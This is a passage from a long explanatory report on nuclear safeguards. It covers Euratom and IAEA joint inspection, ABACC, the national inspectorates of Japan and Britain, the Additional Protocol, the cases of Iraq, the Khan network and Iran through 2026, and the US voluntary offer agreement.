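| How long to keep records | At least five years | While material is in the plant, and at least five years afterwards |
| Mines | Outside the full procedures | Operators keep records and report shipments |
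| What counts as diversion | Use for weapons or for unknown purposes | Any use other than the intended one |

The shorter deadline gives the Commission about two weeks to check the figures before it must send them to the IAEA. Keeping records longer would help with discrepancies that grow slowly, like Tokai's.

The Commission must consult the operator and the member state closely before it sets the rules for a plant, but it doesn't need their consent to most of them. Cameras and seals are an exception, because they are used under arrangements agreed with the operator. Companies can also protect some secrets. The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation 2006/40/Euratom* (2005), which contains the old guidelines, continues the practice of keeping particularly sensitive design information at the plant under seal.

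If a company outside the EU controls a plant, the plant's local managers must still carry out these duties. The managers of Westinghouse's fuel factory in Sweden therefore answer to the Commission, although the group's owners are Canadian. The Euratom Treaty makes the Community the formal owner of most enriched uranium and plutonium in the EU, but gives companies an unlimited right to use what they have lawfully acquired.

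The Commission can also punish a company directly, a power the IAEA lacks. The treaty allows the Commission to issue a warning, withdraw financial or technical help, put the company under outside administration for up to four months, or take away its nuclear material. In 1990 it placed the fuel manufacturer Advanced Nuclear Fuels, at Lingen in Germany, under administration for four months because the company had unknowingly exported enriched uranium to the United States.

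Euratom also inspects civil plants in France, although the NPT does not require it. The regulation exempts plants and material that France has assigned to defence. France and the Commission agree on special procedures for those that might serve civil or defence purposes.

### Joint teams and the 1992 partnership

Euratom and its members without nuclear weapons are all parties to a single safeguards agreement with the IAEA. It came into force in 1977 with seven states and now covers 26. France has a separate voluntary offer agreement with Euratom and the IAEA. Operators send their reports to the European Commission, which forwards the data to the IAEA.

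Passing data through a second body also causes problems. Some operators used to send inventory results before reporting the inventory changes that explained them, and the IAEA's system then issued error warnings. Since 2005, operators that take inventory before the last day of a month have had to split that month's report in two.

Dividing the inspections between Euratom and the IAEA was much harder. In a 1979 document on safeguards in Britain, the European Commission recalled "lengthy and difficult discussions" with the IAEA that had led in 1977 to joint teams for enrichment plants, reprocessing plants and other plants with significant amounts of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Each team used one set of working papers and, where possible, one agreed seal. An inspector from either body could do a task that needed only one person, but tasks that needed more people had to include inspectors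 from both. Both bodies received identical copies of the data and could analyse samples separately, so each could draw its "own independent conclusion". Neither body was in charge of the team, but requests to the operator normally went through the Euratom inspector.

The document includes examples of how many days each body would spend at typical plants.

| Plant | Euratom | IAEA |
|---|---|---|
| Fast breeder reactor with 1,000 kg of plutonium | 50 | 45 |
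| Fuel store for such a reactor | 300 | 300 |
| Reprocessing plant, 1,000 kg of plutonium a year | 670 | 630 |
| Plutonium fuel factory, 300 kg of plutonium a year | 530 | 500 |
| Power station with graphite reactors | 50 | 48 |

*Planned routine inspection in person-days a year, from the European Commission's 1979 examples.*

Joint teams spared the company answering the same questions twice, but they hardly reduced the number of inspectors. The reprocessing plant would have had 1,300 person-days of inspection a year, although INFCIRC/153 would cap the IAEA's share at 949. The IAEA did nearly as much work as Euratom at plants where Euratom already provided level II assurance.

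In April 1992, the IAEA and the European Commission agreed on the New Partnership Approach. Under its principle of "one job, one person", an inspector from either body carried out a task and both bodies used the result. They also agreed to share instruments, laboratory work and training, while each continued to draw its own conclusions. The IAEA's budget had barely grown for years, and it needed inspectors elsewhere. The new approach saved the IAEA a good deal of effort in Europe, but it left fewer tasks with a second person watching.

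### Argentina and Brazil inspect each other

Argentina and Brazil send inspectors to each other's plants through the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), which the two governments founded in 1991. ABACC has a small permanent staff in Rio de Janeiro and borrows most of its inspectors from the two countries' nuclear authorities.

Argentina and Brazil had both secretly developed uranium enrichment under military governments, and they long refused to join the NPT, which they considered discriminatory. After civilians returned to power in the 1980s, the two presidents began visiting each other's nuclear sites, including the enrichment plants. In July 1991 the governments agreed to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes and created a common accounting system, run by a joint agency, ABACC. That December they signed an agreement with ABACC and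 the IAEA that put all their nuclear material under safeguards. It came into force in 1994, before either country had joined the NPT.

ABACC's design relies on each country wanting to know what its neighbour is doing. An Argentine inspector has little reason to protect a Brazilian plant. But the incentive to inspect strictly weakens as the rivalry fades, and each side may go easy on the other in the hope of the same treatment. The IAEA therefore inspects too, and coordinates its visits with ABACC's.

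Mutual inspection did not settle the problem of commercial secrets either. In 2004 Brazil put panels around the centrifuges at its new enrichment plant at Resende to hide their design, and the IAEA objected that its inspectors could see too little. A compromise later that year let inspectors see more of the pipework but still not the centrifuges. The plant belongs to a state company, so Brazil was protecting its own technology. Still, in 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear export controls, decided that a regional accounting system like ABACC could temporarily substitute for an Additional Protocol when a country wants to buy enrichment or reprocessing technology.

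### Japan's own inspectors

Japan wanted treatment equal to Euratom's but had no regional partners. When its safeguards agreement came into force in 1977, a protocol to the agreement guaranteed Japan treatment no less favourable than the IAEA gives to other states or groups with equally independent and effective systems. To qualify, Japan had to build a national inspectorate that does its own verification of nuclear material.

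Japanese law authorizes the Nuclear Regulation Authority to inspect company plants for safeguards. The Nuclear Material Control Center, the foundation that processes the companies' reports, also carries out many of the inspections for the government. National and IAEA inspectors often visit a plant together, so the company has to stop work and open its stores only once.

Japan's system is weaker than Euratom's or ABACC's in one respect, because every national inspector ultimately works for one government. If that government wanted to hide something, the only inspectors from other countries would be the IAEA's.

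### Britain after Euratom

Britain had to replace Euratom's inspectorate when it left the EU, because in March 2017 it gave notice that it would leave Euratom as well. Many people thought this step unnecessary, according to *BREXATOM* (2019). The government made the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which already regulated nuclear safety and security, the state authority for safeguards. ONR therefore began with a large technical staff, but Euratom had previously done most of the safeguards work.

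The Institute for Government, a London think tank, counted 384 technical specialists at ONR and estimated that ONR would need 20 more inspectors to run a regime similar to Euratom's. It warned that training a new inspector takes five years. Mina Golshan, who led the project at ONR, told a UK parliamentary committee that it was "unrealistic" to expect a system equivalent to Euratom's by the planned departure in March 2019.

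ONR set itself the lower initial target of meeting Britain's obligations to the IAEA. When ONR had recruited its first 13 safeguards officers, Utility Week reported that ONR expected to need 20 to 25 staff for this, including accountants and data specialists. Golshan later told the UK Parliament that ONR had met its recruitment target and would be ready to meet those obligations on the day of departure. ONR did not have to do so that day, because the withdrawal agreement kept Euratom's arrangements in place during a transition period. The new system started at 11 p.m. on 31 December 2020, with its own inspectors, accountants and reporting software, according to ONR (2020). That was nearly four years after Britain had given notice.

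*The Draft Nuclear Safeguards Fees Regulations 20XX* (2020), an assessment by the business ministry, BEIS, put the cost of running the system at £123 million over the ten years from April 2022, including a 20 per cent allowance for the usual underestimation of costs. About £60 million was for inspection and assessment, and £50 million for accountancy, which includes checking operators' reports and translating them into the IAEA's format. The work would take 7,242 person-days a year, or roughly 33 full-time staff. Sellafield accounted for £59 million and Urenco's Capenhurst site for £26 million.

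Taxpayers funded the system at first, and operators have paid most of the cost since April 2022. However, BEIS expected government-owned companies, such as Sellafield, to pay £74 million of the £123 million, so much of the money would only move between public accounts. BEIS also saw a risk that fees could make new holders of nuclear material less likely to come forward.

The energy ministry's *Post Implementation Review 2019 Nuclear Safeguards Regulations* (DESNZ, 2023), the first official review, found the new regime "broadly successful". Of its respondents, 33 per cent thought the regime had been very successful in matching Euratom's coverage and effectiveness, and 55 per cent moderately successful. Judging by these percentages, there were probably only nine respondents, including ONR, and the ministry was reviewing its own regulations. The IAEA continued to reach safeguards conclusions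 for Britain, which is firmer evidence of success. But some copied deadlines did not suit the new arrangement. Operators had to notify ONR of exports at least seven days ahead, and the ministry wanted 15 so that Britain could meet its international obligations.

Companies complained most about a new requirement to write detailed accountancy and control plans. Some thought ONR's demands disproportionate and inconsistent, and ONR acknowledged that newer inspectors sometimes treated its guidance as a checklist. Most companies that gave a figure had spent between £400,000 and £900,000 in two and a half years. The government had estimated the cost to all businesses at £1.3 million over ten years. In 2026 ministers brought amendments based on the review to Parliament (Westminster Brief, *Nuclear Safeguards (EU Exit and Fees) (Amendment) Regulations 2026*, 2026).

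ONR's *Safeguards Annual Report 2025* describes its routine work. ONR received reports from 67 material balance areas and regulated more than 130 small holders, such as universities. It sent the IAEA over a thousand reports with about 500,000 lines of data. Some of these didn't match the plants' records, because the British regulations and the agreement with the IAEA have different requirements and figures change when converted between them. ONR carried out 20 on-site inspections, down from 26 in its *Safeguards Annual Report 2024*, and asked for improvements after two of them. The IAEA carried out 31 inspections at four British facilities in 2025.

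The UK's *Nuclear Safeguards (EU Exit) Regulations 2019* allow ONR to make independent measurements, observe sampling and use surveillance. But the inspections in ONR's 2025 report mainly check records, stocktaking, design information and operators' control systems, which is closer to level I than to Euratom's verification of the material itself. This is enough for Britain because it is a nuclear-weapon state and the IAEA selects only a few of its facilities for inspection. If a country under a comprehensive safeguards agreement replaced Euratom in this way, it would probably have to accept more IAEA inspection.

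### Whether inspectors go easy on their own side's firms

During the NPT negotiations, the Soviet Union objected that Euratom's members would in effect be inspecting themselves. This criticism applies even more strongly to a national inspectorate, because its government may own the plants, want them to win export orders and fear embarrassment if plutonium goes missing.

Two earlier cases give the objection some support. Japan had its own inspectors at the time of the plutonium dust affair at Tokai, yet the operator acted only after press reports. At Thorp, Euratom officials had vouched for the accounting system before the leak. Neither case proves favouritism. The Euratom officials may have shared the operator's confidence in the equipment, which would be just as harmful to the accounts. There is also evidence against the objection, since the Commission punished the company at Lingen and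 British companies have complained that their inspectors ask too much.

Joint teams are a partial answer, because an IAEA inspector works alongside the regional or national one. But under the 1979 arrangements both bodies relied on common working papers, and an inspector from either body could do many tasks alone. An error or a favour would therefore have entered both bodies' files. The 1992 partnership saves more effort and so depends more on trust.

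Independent measurement is a stronger safeguard. If the IAEA analyses its own half of a sample, a lenient national or regional inspector can't change the result without tampering with the sample before the two bodies divide it. The IAEA therefore needs to watch staff take the sample and to choose some of the items to measure.

The IAEA can increase its inspection effort if it loses confidence in a state's inspectorate. This gives the state a reason to keep its inspectorate honest, since its companies would otherwise face more visits. However, the IAEA first has to notice the problem, most likely through its own measurements. The ceilings on routine inspection and the IAEA's budget also limit how much effort it can add.

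It also matters who employs the inspectors. A German government that wanted to divert plutonium from a German company would have to deceive inspectors from other European countries, and a Brazilian government would have to deceive Argentines. Japan's and Britain's national inspection teams include no inspectors from neighbouring countries, so safeguards there have to rely more on the IAEA's own measurements.

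## Undeclared activity and what follows when a state fails to comply

National, regional and IAEA inspectors spend most of their time at plants that a government has declared. An operator's ledger can be accurate even if the government is enriching uranium at an undeclared site. Safeguards specialists therefore distinguish between the correctness of a declaration and its completeness.

### Correct and complete declarations

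A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it includes everything the state should have declared. Suppose a state declares 1,000 drums of uranium powder, but 50 of them contain sand. If inspectors open 60 drums at random, they have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the false ones. Even opening all 1,000 drums would not reveal an undeclared store elsewhere. Inspectors can't take a random sample of undeclared places either, because they have no list of them.

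The accounts give some indirect help in detecting a secret plant. If the plant uses declared uranium, the loss may appear as material unaccounted for (MUF), but using uranium from an unreported import does not change the accounts.

Declared material can also contain evidence of activity that a state has left out. In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on one occasion. One isotope of plutonium decays into americium, so a laboratory can estimate how long ago the plutonium was separated. Samples that North Korea let inspectors take indicated that its staff had separated plutonium several times. The test was possible only because North Korea had declared some plutonium.

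INFCIRC/153 gives the IAEA the right and the obligation to ensure that safeguards apply to all nuclear material in peaceful activities, and the Board confirmed in the 1990s that this includes checking that a state's declarations are complete. But most of the tools in the agreement, such as strategic points and routine inspections, apply to declared material.

### Iraq's hidden programme

Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement from 1972. It declared research reactors and their fuel at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and inspectors who visited about twice a year found the material in place. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council required Iraq to let the IAEA look anywhere. Inspectors then uncovered a weapons programme that had employed thousands of people. Iraq had been building calutrons (large magnetic machines that separate uranium isotopes), developing centrifuges and designing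 a bomb. When inspectors photographed trucks carrying away calutron parts in June 1991, Iraqi soldiers fired into the air. In July the Board found Iraq in non-compliance, its first such finding.

Some of the hidden work took place at Tuwaitha, in buildings near the ones the inspectors visited. Their access covered only the agreed strategic points, so they had no routine right to enter the other buildings. Iraqi scientists had also irradiated undeclared uranium in a declared reactor and separated a few grams of plutonium.

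Iraq's declarations about its reactor fuel were largely correct, but inspectors learned almost nothing about the rest of the programme by verifying them. Even the declared fuel was less secure than it appeared in the accounts. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash effort to extract highly enriched uranium from the fuel for a single bomb. The Gulf War interrupted the work, and the IAEA learned of the plan only in 1995, after the official who had overseen Iraq's weapons programmes defected. If Iraq had extracted the uranium between two inspections, inspectors might have discovered the loss only after Iraq had the uranium metal.

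In 1992 the Board confirmed that the IAEA could request special inspections at undeclared places. The IAEA then sorted further reforms into those it could adopt under existing agreements and those that needed new legal powers. The second group became the Model Additional Protocol, INFCIRC/540, which the Board approved in 1997. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation Guide for States with Small Quantities Protocols* (2013), the protocol's purpose is to help the IAEA assure others that a state has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

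### What the Additional Protocol adds

Under the Additional Protocol, a government reports on related industry and research as well as on nuclear material and plants. It describes every building on each nuclear site, its uranium mines, its nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, and its nuclear plans for the next ten years. It also reports companies that make certain equipment, such as centrifuge rotor tubes, and exports of specialised nuclear equipment.

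These duties apply to private companies, but some are weaker than others. The government must declare research that it funds, authorises or controls. For private research on enrichment or reprocessing that it doesn't control, it need only make "every reasonable effort" to provide information. INFCIRC/540 thus allows for the possibility that a government doesn't know everything its companies do.

Inspectors can follow up through complementary access, which means visits outside the routine inspections.

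| Where inspectors want to go | Normal minimum notice | If the government can't provide access |
|---|---|---|
| Any place on a nuclear site, during an inspection already under way there | 2 hours | No alternative |
| Any place on a nuclear site, at other times | 24 hours | No alternative |
| Other declared places, such as a factory making rotor tubes | 24 hours | It must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA by other means |
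| Any other place the IAEA names, to take environmental samples | 24 hours | It must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA at nearby places or by other means |

*Simplified from Articles 4 and 5 of INFCIRC/540.*

The access described in the first two rows would have let inspectors into the neighbouring buildings at Tuwaitha. The last row matters most for a secret plant because the place need not appear in any declaration, but it also gives the government the most room to offer an alternative. The IAEA may not use complementary access to check every declaration mechanically. It has to give its reasons in writing, and it normally has to let the government explain an inconsistency before seeking access to resolve it.

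Environmental sampling makes short visits useful. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cloths, from which a laboratory can pick out particles far too small to see and measure their isotopes. Early in 2023, the IAEA found particles enriched to 83.7 per cent at Fordow, a plant where Iran had declared no enrichment above 60 per cent. Iran attributed them to unintended fluctuations in the process. A particle shows that enriched uranium was present but not who enriched it, and second-hand equipment can bring particles from another country. INFCIRC/540 also provides for sampling air, water or soil over wide areas, but only with the Board's approval, which the IAEA has never received.

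IAEA analysts now work out which undeclared steps each state would have to take to get a bomb. Experts from 13 countries and the European Commission helped them define a model of a secret plant with standard processing times, which makes estimates for different states comparable. The analysts then set targets for detecting each step, using complementary access and headquarters work such as studying open-source information.

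All of this is possible only where a government has agreed to it. In mid-2025, 47 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had no Additional Protocol in force. Thirteen states still had the original small quantities protocol, which suspends the duty to send an initial report on nuclear material and the IAEA's right to verify it, so the IAEA draws no conclusion for them. Saudi Arabia gave up its outdated small quantities protocol in the year to June 2025.

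### Managed access

An inspector who can enter a factory at a day's notice may see commercially sensitive information. Article 7 of INFCIRC/540 therefore lets a government request managed access to protect such information, to prevent the spread of information useful for making weapons, or to meet safety or security rules. The government can tell the IAEA in its declaration which places are likely to need managed access.

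At a factory that winds rotor tubes from carbon fibre, staff might cover the winding machines, switch off screens and lock away drawings. Inspectors could still enter the hall, look for equipment that needs uranium and wipe the floor for particles. These arrangements must not prevent the IAEA from doing the checks it needs to give credible assurance that the place contains no undeclared nuclear material or activity.

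Managed access can work because inspectors need to know only whether anyone has handled uranium or plutonium in the room, and wiping surfaces with a cotton cloth can often show that without revealing how the machines work. A secret is harder to protect when inspectors have to check the secret itself, as they nearly did in the centrifuge halls at Almelo. Unlike a special material balance area, managed access lets inspectors into the room and hides only particular objects. The United States went further in its version and kept the right to exclude places on national security grounds.

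### The Khan network's suppliers

Iraq's government knew about its secret programme, but governments may also fail to declare things because they don't know about them. The businesses that Abdul Qadeer Khan used show how much governments can miss. Khan had taken centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s, and he later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Middlemen in Dubai placed orders with workshops and trading firms in several countries, including Malaysia, Turkey, South Africa and Switzerland.

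In October 2003, officials in Italy removed centrifuge parts bound for Libya from the ship *BBC China*. A Malaysian engineering company had made the parts and maintained that it didn't know what they were for. They contained no uranium, so neither the company nor the government had anything to enter in a nuclear material account. All of Malaysia's declared material could have been accounted for when the ship sailed. Libya gave up its programme that December and let the IAEA in.

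An Additional Protocol would have required Malaysia to report exports of many kinds of centrifuge parts, but Malaysia did not have one in force. Even with one, officials could have reported the shipment only if they had recognised the parts, which is difficult when a middleman orders a few components from each of several workshops. Relying on Malaysia's declarations would therefore have failed even if its government was honest.

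Iran had bought centrifuge designs and parts through Khan's intermediaries since the late 1980s. In 2003 IAEA inspectors asked to take samples at a workshop of the Kalaye Electric Company in Tehran, which belonged to Iran's atomic energy organisation. Iran refused for months and renovated the building before it agreed. The samples still contained highly enriched uranium, contradicting Iran's earlier denial that it had tested centrifuges with uranium. Iran then admitted testing them there, but claimed that the highly enriched particles had arrived on imported parts. The IAEA needed Pakistan's help to check this claim. In 2005 Pakistan gave it some centrifuge components for comparison, and the results largely supported Iran's explanation.

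Afterwards the Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 (2004), which requires every state to pass and enforce laws against such trade by private groups and to control exports. The IAEA also began to collect reports of suspicious orders that companies volunteered with their governments' consent. National courts in Germany, South Africa and Switzerland, rather than the IAEA, eventually convicted some of the businessmen. Pakistan pardoned Khan and didn't let the IAEA question him directly.

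### What the Board can do to a state

The Board, which has 35 member governments, can act in stages. Under paragraph 18 of INFCIRC/153, it may call on the state to take, without delay, any action the Board decides is "essential and urgent" to verify that nobody has diverted material. If the IAEA still can't verify this, paragraph 19 lets the Board use Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute.

Article XII.C provides for the Board to call on a non-compliant state to comply and to report the non-compliance to all IAEA members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. If the state doesn't correct the problem within a reasonable time, the Board can cut or suspend the help that the IAEA and its members give it and ask for the return of material and equipment. The IAEA can also suspend a persistent offender's membership rights. In 2007 the Board curtailed or froze 22 of Iran's 55 IAEA technical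 cooperation projects. Such cuts are a modest penalty for a country with its own enrichment plants, so serious pressure has to come from the Security Council or from other governments.

These measures all fall on the state. They affect companies indirectly, and not in proportion to the companies' own conduct. A private utility with perfect records could lose its foreign fuel because its government had hidden a centrifuge plant somewhere else. The Security Council can also name companies, as it did in Resolution 1737 (2006), which told all UN members to freeze the assets of Iranian bodies, including Kalaye Electric. Even then, it relied on each government to carry out the freeze.

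The Board also has discretion over whether to call a breach non-compliance. In 2004 South Korea, which had just brought its Additional Protocol into force, told the IAEA that scientists at a state institute had enriched about 0.2 g of uranium with lasers four years earlier. The government said it had not authorised the work or known about it. The Board expressed serious concern but did not find South Korea in non-compliance. Preparing the new declaration had prompted the government to question its own laboratories, and it probably helped South Korea that the government reported what it found. However, the decision wasn't purely legal, since South Korea was an ally of several influential Board members.

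When North Korea refused a special inspection of two sites in 1993, the Board reported the refusal to the Security Council, which called on the country to comply. North Korea eventually left the NPT and tested a bomb in 2006. The IAEA had detected the gap in North Korea's declaration and the Board had used its main power, but neither was enough to make a determined government open the sites.

### Iran before the attacks of June 2025

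Iran has had a comprehensive safeguards agreement since 1974. It applied the Additional Protocol voluntarily from 2003 to 2006 and again from 2016 to February 2021, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). The IAEA used access under the protocol to take samples at places Iran had never declared, and found uranium particles that Iran could not credibly explain. The Board requested an assessment in November 2024. In that assessment, completed in May 2025, the IAEA concluded that three of the places had belonged to an organised secret programme that lasted until the early 2000s, and that some of the work had used undeclared nuclear material. A fourth place, a warehouse in Tehran, had stored nuclear material or heavily contaminated equipment until 2018. Iran denies having had such a programme.

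Iran and the IAEA also disagree about when a new plant has to be declared. Iran's original Subsidiary Arrangements required design information "normally not later than 180 days" before a plant first received nuclear material. A government could therefore spend years building an enrichment plant without having to report it until about six months before the material arrived. The Board's 1992 rule, known as modified Code 3.1, requires design information as soon as the government decides to build. Iran accepted the rule in 2003, suspended it in 2007, and in 2009 disclosed the Fordow plant, which it was already building inside a mountain.

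In February 2021, Iran again stopped applying modified Code 3.1. The IAEA maintains that this is unlawful, because Article 39 of Iran's agreement allows changes to the Subsidiary Arrangements only if both sides agree. It also describes Iran as the only state with a comprehensive agreement and significant nuclear activities that doesn't apply the rule. Because Iran doesn't apply it, the IAEA has received no early designs for reactors that Iran has publicly announced.

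On 12 June 2025 the Board found that Iran's failures to cooperate over the undeclared places amounted to non-compliance. The same day, Iran notified the IAEA of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that day. Seventeen months later, the IAEA still didn't know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats believe it lies in a tunnel network at Isfahan.

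### The stockpile that nobody can verify

In Iran too, inspectors could verify declared material well before the attacks. The IAEA estimated that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium, including 440.9 kg enriched up to 60 per cent, of which it had verified 432.9 kg. At 60 per cent, 440.9 kg contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

Israel and the United States attacked seven declared plants that contained nuclear material. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and in July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. The IAEA replied that a state can't suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. It asked for a special report on the damaged plants and their material, which Iran has not sent. Without reports or visits, the IAEA has only the last known figure of 440.9 kg, and it is long past its one-month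 detection goal for such material.

In September 2025 Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspections, and by 11 November inspectors had carried out 11 visits, all to undamaged facilities. On 20 November the Board adopted another resolution demanding information, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement over, according to the text of a later IAEA report published by the Iranian news site Tabnak. War resumed on 28 February 2026. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) reports that inspectors have since reached only the Bushehr nuclear power station, most recently in September. Bushehr runs on Russian fuel enriched to 4.5 per cent, so it is one of the places where diversion is least worrying.

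In June 2026 the Board told Iran to declare its remaining enriched uranium and let inspectors verify it. On 9 September it voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* notes that reporting Iran needed a separate resolution, 15 months after the finding of non-compliance.

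The Board had last reported Iran in 2006. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Security Council then ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and, when it didn't, imposed a series of sanctions. This time Russia and China have condemned the referral as lacking a legal basis, and either can veto new measures. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the resolution "an exercise in futility" in AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). He is probably right about new sanctions, although the sanctions suspended under the 2015 nuclear deal already returned in 2025.

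In November the IAEA reported that it was "not able to conclude" that none of Iran's declared material had been diverted, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. It did not report that Iran had diverted any. Some of the uranium may lie under rubble, and the IAEA believes that more than 200 kg of the uranium enriched to 60 per cent remains at one site. But under paragraph 19, the Board can act if the IAEA is unable to verify that no material has been diverted.

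Iran blames the attacks and the threat of more for the lack of access. In a statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, it argued that the United States, as a Board member, would inevitably learn what inspectors found and might use it to choose targets. The objection is serious because an accurate report on the surviving uranium would include its location, and INFCIRC/153 lets the IAEA give some safeguards information to the Board. The United States, Britain, France and Germany answer that no technical obstacle prevents access, and the IAEA has offered to discuss ways of inspecting that take Iran's security concerns into account. The objection also can't explain Iran's conduct over the undeclared places, which the IAEA had been asking about since 2019, years before the bombing.

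On 29 November 2026 Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, added the condition that the IAEA must condemn the US and Israeli attacks before it could demand access, according to JNS's *Iran: IAEA must condemn US, Israeli strikes before inspecting nuclear sites*.

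## The United States voluntary offer agreement

The NPT requires countries such as Iran to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material, but not the United States, which the treaty allows to keep nuclear weapons. Since 1980, the United States has nevertheless given the IAEA a list of American plants, most of them private, from which the Agency may choose which to safeguard.

### Johnson's offer of 1967

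The IAEA had inspected a few American reactors before the NPT existed. In 1962 it visited three research reactors and a power reactor to test its procedures on plants of different designs, according to *IAEA Domestic Inspections in the US*, a paper by White-Horton and Lane, specialists from Oak Ridge National Laboratory and the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobby. Another agreement on American reactors came into force in August 1964 (IAEA, *The Text of the Agreement for the Application of Agency Safeguards*, 1964).

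The United States made the much larger offer because West Germany, Japan and other industrial states complained that their American competitors would escape inspection. Negotiators had tried and failed to write safeguards for the nuclear-weapon states into the NPT. By late 1967 the dispute was a serious obstacle, according to *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy Agency*, a history published by the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation.

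On 2 December 1967 President Lyndon Johnson said the United States was not asking any country to accept safeguards it was unwilling to accept itself. He said that once safeguards applied under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States would open all its nuclear activities to the IAEA, "excluding only those with direct national security significance". Britain made a similar offer two days later. The State Department credits the two offers with winning over the main industrial countries. The department has an interest in saying so, but West Germany and Japan also publicly stressed the importance of the offers.

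Inspecting every plant eligible under the offers would have doubled the IAEA's safeguards budget, because the two countries had as many such plants as all the non-nuclear-weapon states together. During the committee's talks of 1970 and 1971, Australia and several other countries proposed that the IAEA fully inspect only plants of advanced design and plants that mattered in international competition. Italy, Japan and West Germany agreed. They had wanted equal treatment, but they would also have had to help pay for inspecting ordinary American power stations that did not compete abroad.

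Australia and others still wanted every eligible plant to carry some of the burden, for example by submitting design information and accounts. The IAEA feared that so many reports would overwhelm its staff. The negotiators therefore added a protocol, now called the Reporting Protocol, under which the IAEA can select any number of plants to report without undergoing routine inspections.

The IAEA's Board approved the agreement in September 1976, and the United States and the IAEA signed it on 18 November 1977. The Senate consented unanimously on 2 July 1980, and the agreement came into force on 9 December that year. The IAEA published it as *The Text of the Agreement of 18 November 1977* (INFCIRC/288), and specialists usually refer to it by that number. The first list of eligible plants contained more than 200.

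### What the agreement says

Much of INFCIRC/288 repeats INFCIRC/153, including the limits on inspection, the notice periods and the protection of commercial secrets. Article 3(c) requires the IAEA to use the same procedures as at similar plants in non-nuclear-weapon states. Without that rule, an American fuel factory could have faced easier inspections than its Japanese competitor, which would have defeated the purpose of the offer. The two documents differ mainly because the United States may legally make nuclear weapons.

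| | Comprehensive safeguards agreement | INFCIRC/288 |
|---|---|---|
| Material covered | All nuclear material in peaceful activities | Material in plants that the United States lists and the IAEA selects (Articles 1 to 3) |
| What the IAEA tries to detect | Diversion to weapons or unknown purposes | Withdrawal of material in ways the agreement doesn't allow (Article 28) |
| Moving material to military use | Only for non-explosive uses such as submarine reactors, under an arrangement with the IAEA | Allowed at any time, normally with advance notice (Articles 12 and 34) |
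| When the Board can treat the state as in breach | When the IAEA can't verify that nobody diverted material | When the Board finds non-compliance (Article 18) |
| Duration | As long as the state belongs to the NPT | The same, but either side can leave on six months' notice if they can't agree on necessary changes (Article 26) |

The United States could thus lawfully take plutonium from a selected plant and put it into a warhead, as long as it told the IAEA before the plutonium left. In exceptional circumstances, it can remove a plant from the list without advance notice. An inspector at an American plant can therefore confirm that the government is reporting honestly about that plant, but not that the country's civilian nuclear material stays in civilian use.

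The difference in the Board's powers could matter after an unexplained loss. If NUMEC's plant had been under INFCIRC/288, the United States would have had to send a special report on the missing 90 kg of uranium. But Article 18 would not have let the Board act on the uncertainty alone, which paragraph 19 of INFCIRC/153 allows.

Article 2(c) requires the IAEA to take account of the US government's duty to avoid discriminating between American firms in similar positions when it selects plants. A fuel company would have a fair complaint if its plant hosted inspectors for ten years while its rival's did not.

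### From the list to the licence

The United States alone decides which plants go on the Eligible Facilities List, and the IAEA has sole discretion over which of them to select. The NRC's *Implementing IAEA Safeguards* describes how a private plant gets onto the list.

When a company applies for a licence to build a plant, the NRC nominates the plant for the list. Federal agencies then assess whether it is "associated with activities of direct national security significance". If they conclude that it isn't, the State Department sends the updated list to Congress and, if Congress does not object, to the IAEA. INFCIRC/288 doesn't define direct national security significance, and the IAEA has no say in the assessment.

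Approval of updates to the list of eligible facilities is slow. The NRC's *U.S. – IAEA Safeguards Agreement* page, last reviewed in December 2020, shows the 2019 update as still awaiting approval. The previous version, the NRC's *U.S. Facilities Eligible for IAEA Safeguards* (2018), is 43 pages long and names each power reactor and its owner. It includes closed reactors, such as the Three Mile Island unit that partly melted in 1979, where about 1,000 kg of fuel debris remains.

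The IAEA usually selects plants that trade internationally, plants where it can gain experience useful in other countries, or plants that the US government has asked it to safeguard. Before choosing a plant, it discusses with American officials whether the plant would serve the purpose.

After a selection, the government has 45 days to send design information, which the company and the NRC prepare together. The first inventory is due within 30 days after the end of the month in which the plant was selected. If the IAEA has selected the plant for inspection, its inspectors work under ad hoc arrangements until the facility attachment is ready. The agreement sets a target of 90 days for the detailed arrangements, but the first attachments took about a year, from early 1981 to early 1982.

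Federal regulations in 10 CFR Part 75 (eCFR, *Safeguards on Nuclear Material*) turn these promises into duties for companies. A company that receives the NRC's written notice must submit the information, follow written accounting procedures and admit IAEA inspectors. The company gets a reasonable opportunity to help draft the facility attachment and comment on it. The NRC then amends the company's licence to include the attachment's contents, and can impose the amendment by order if the company doesn't accept it.

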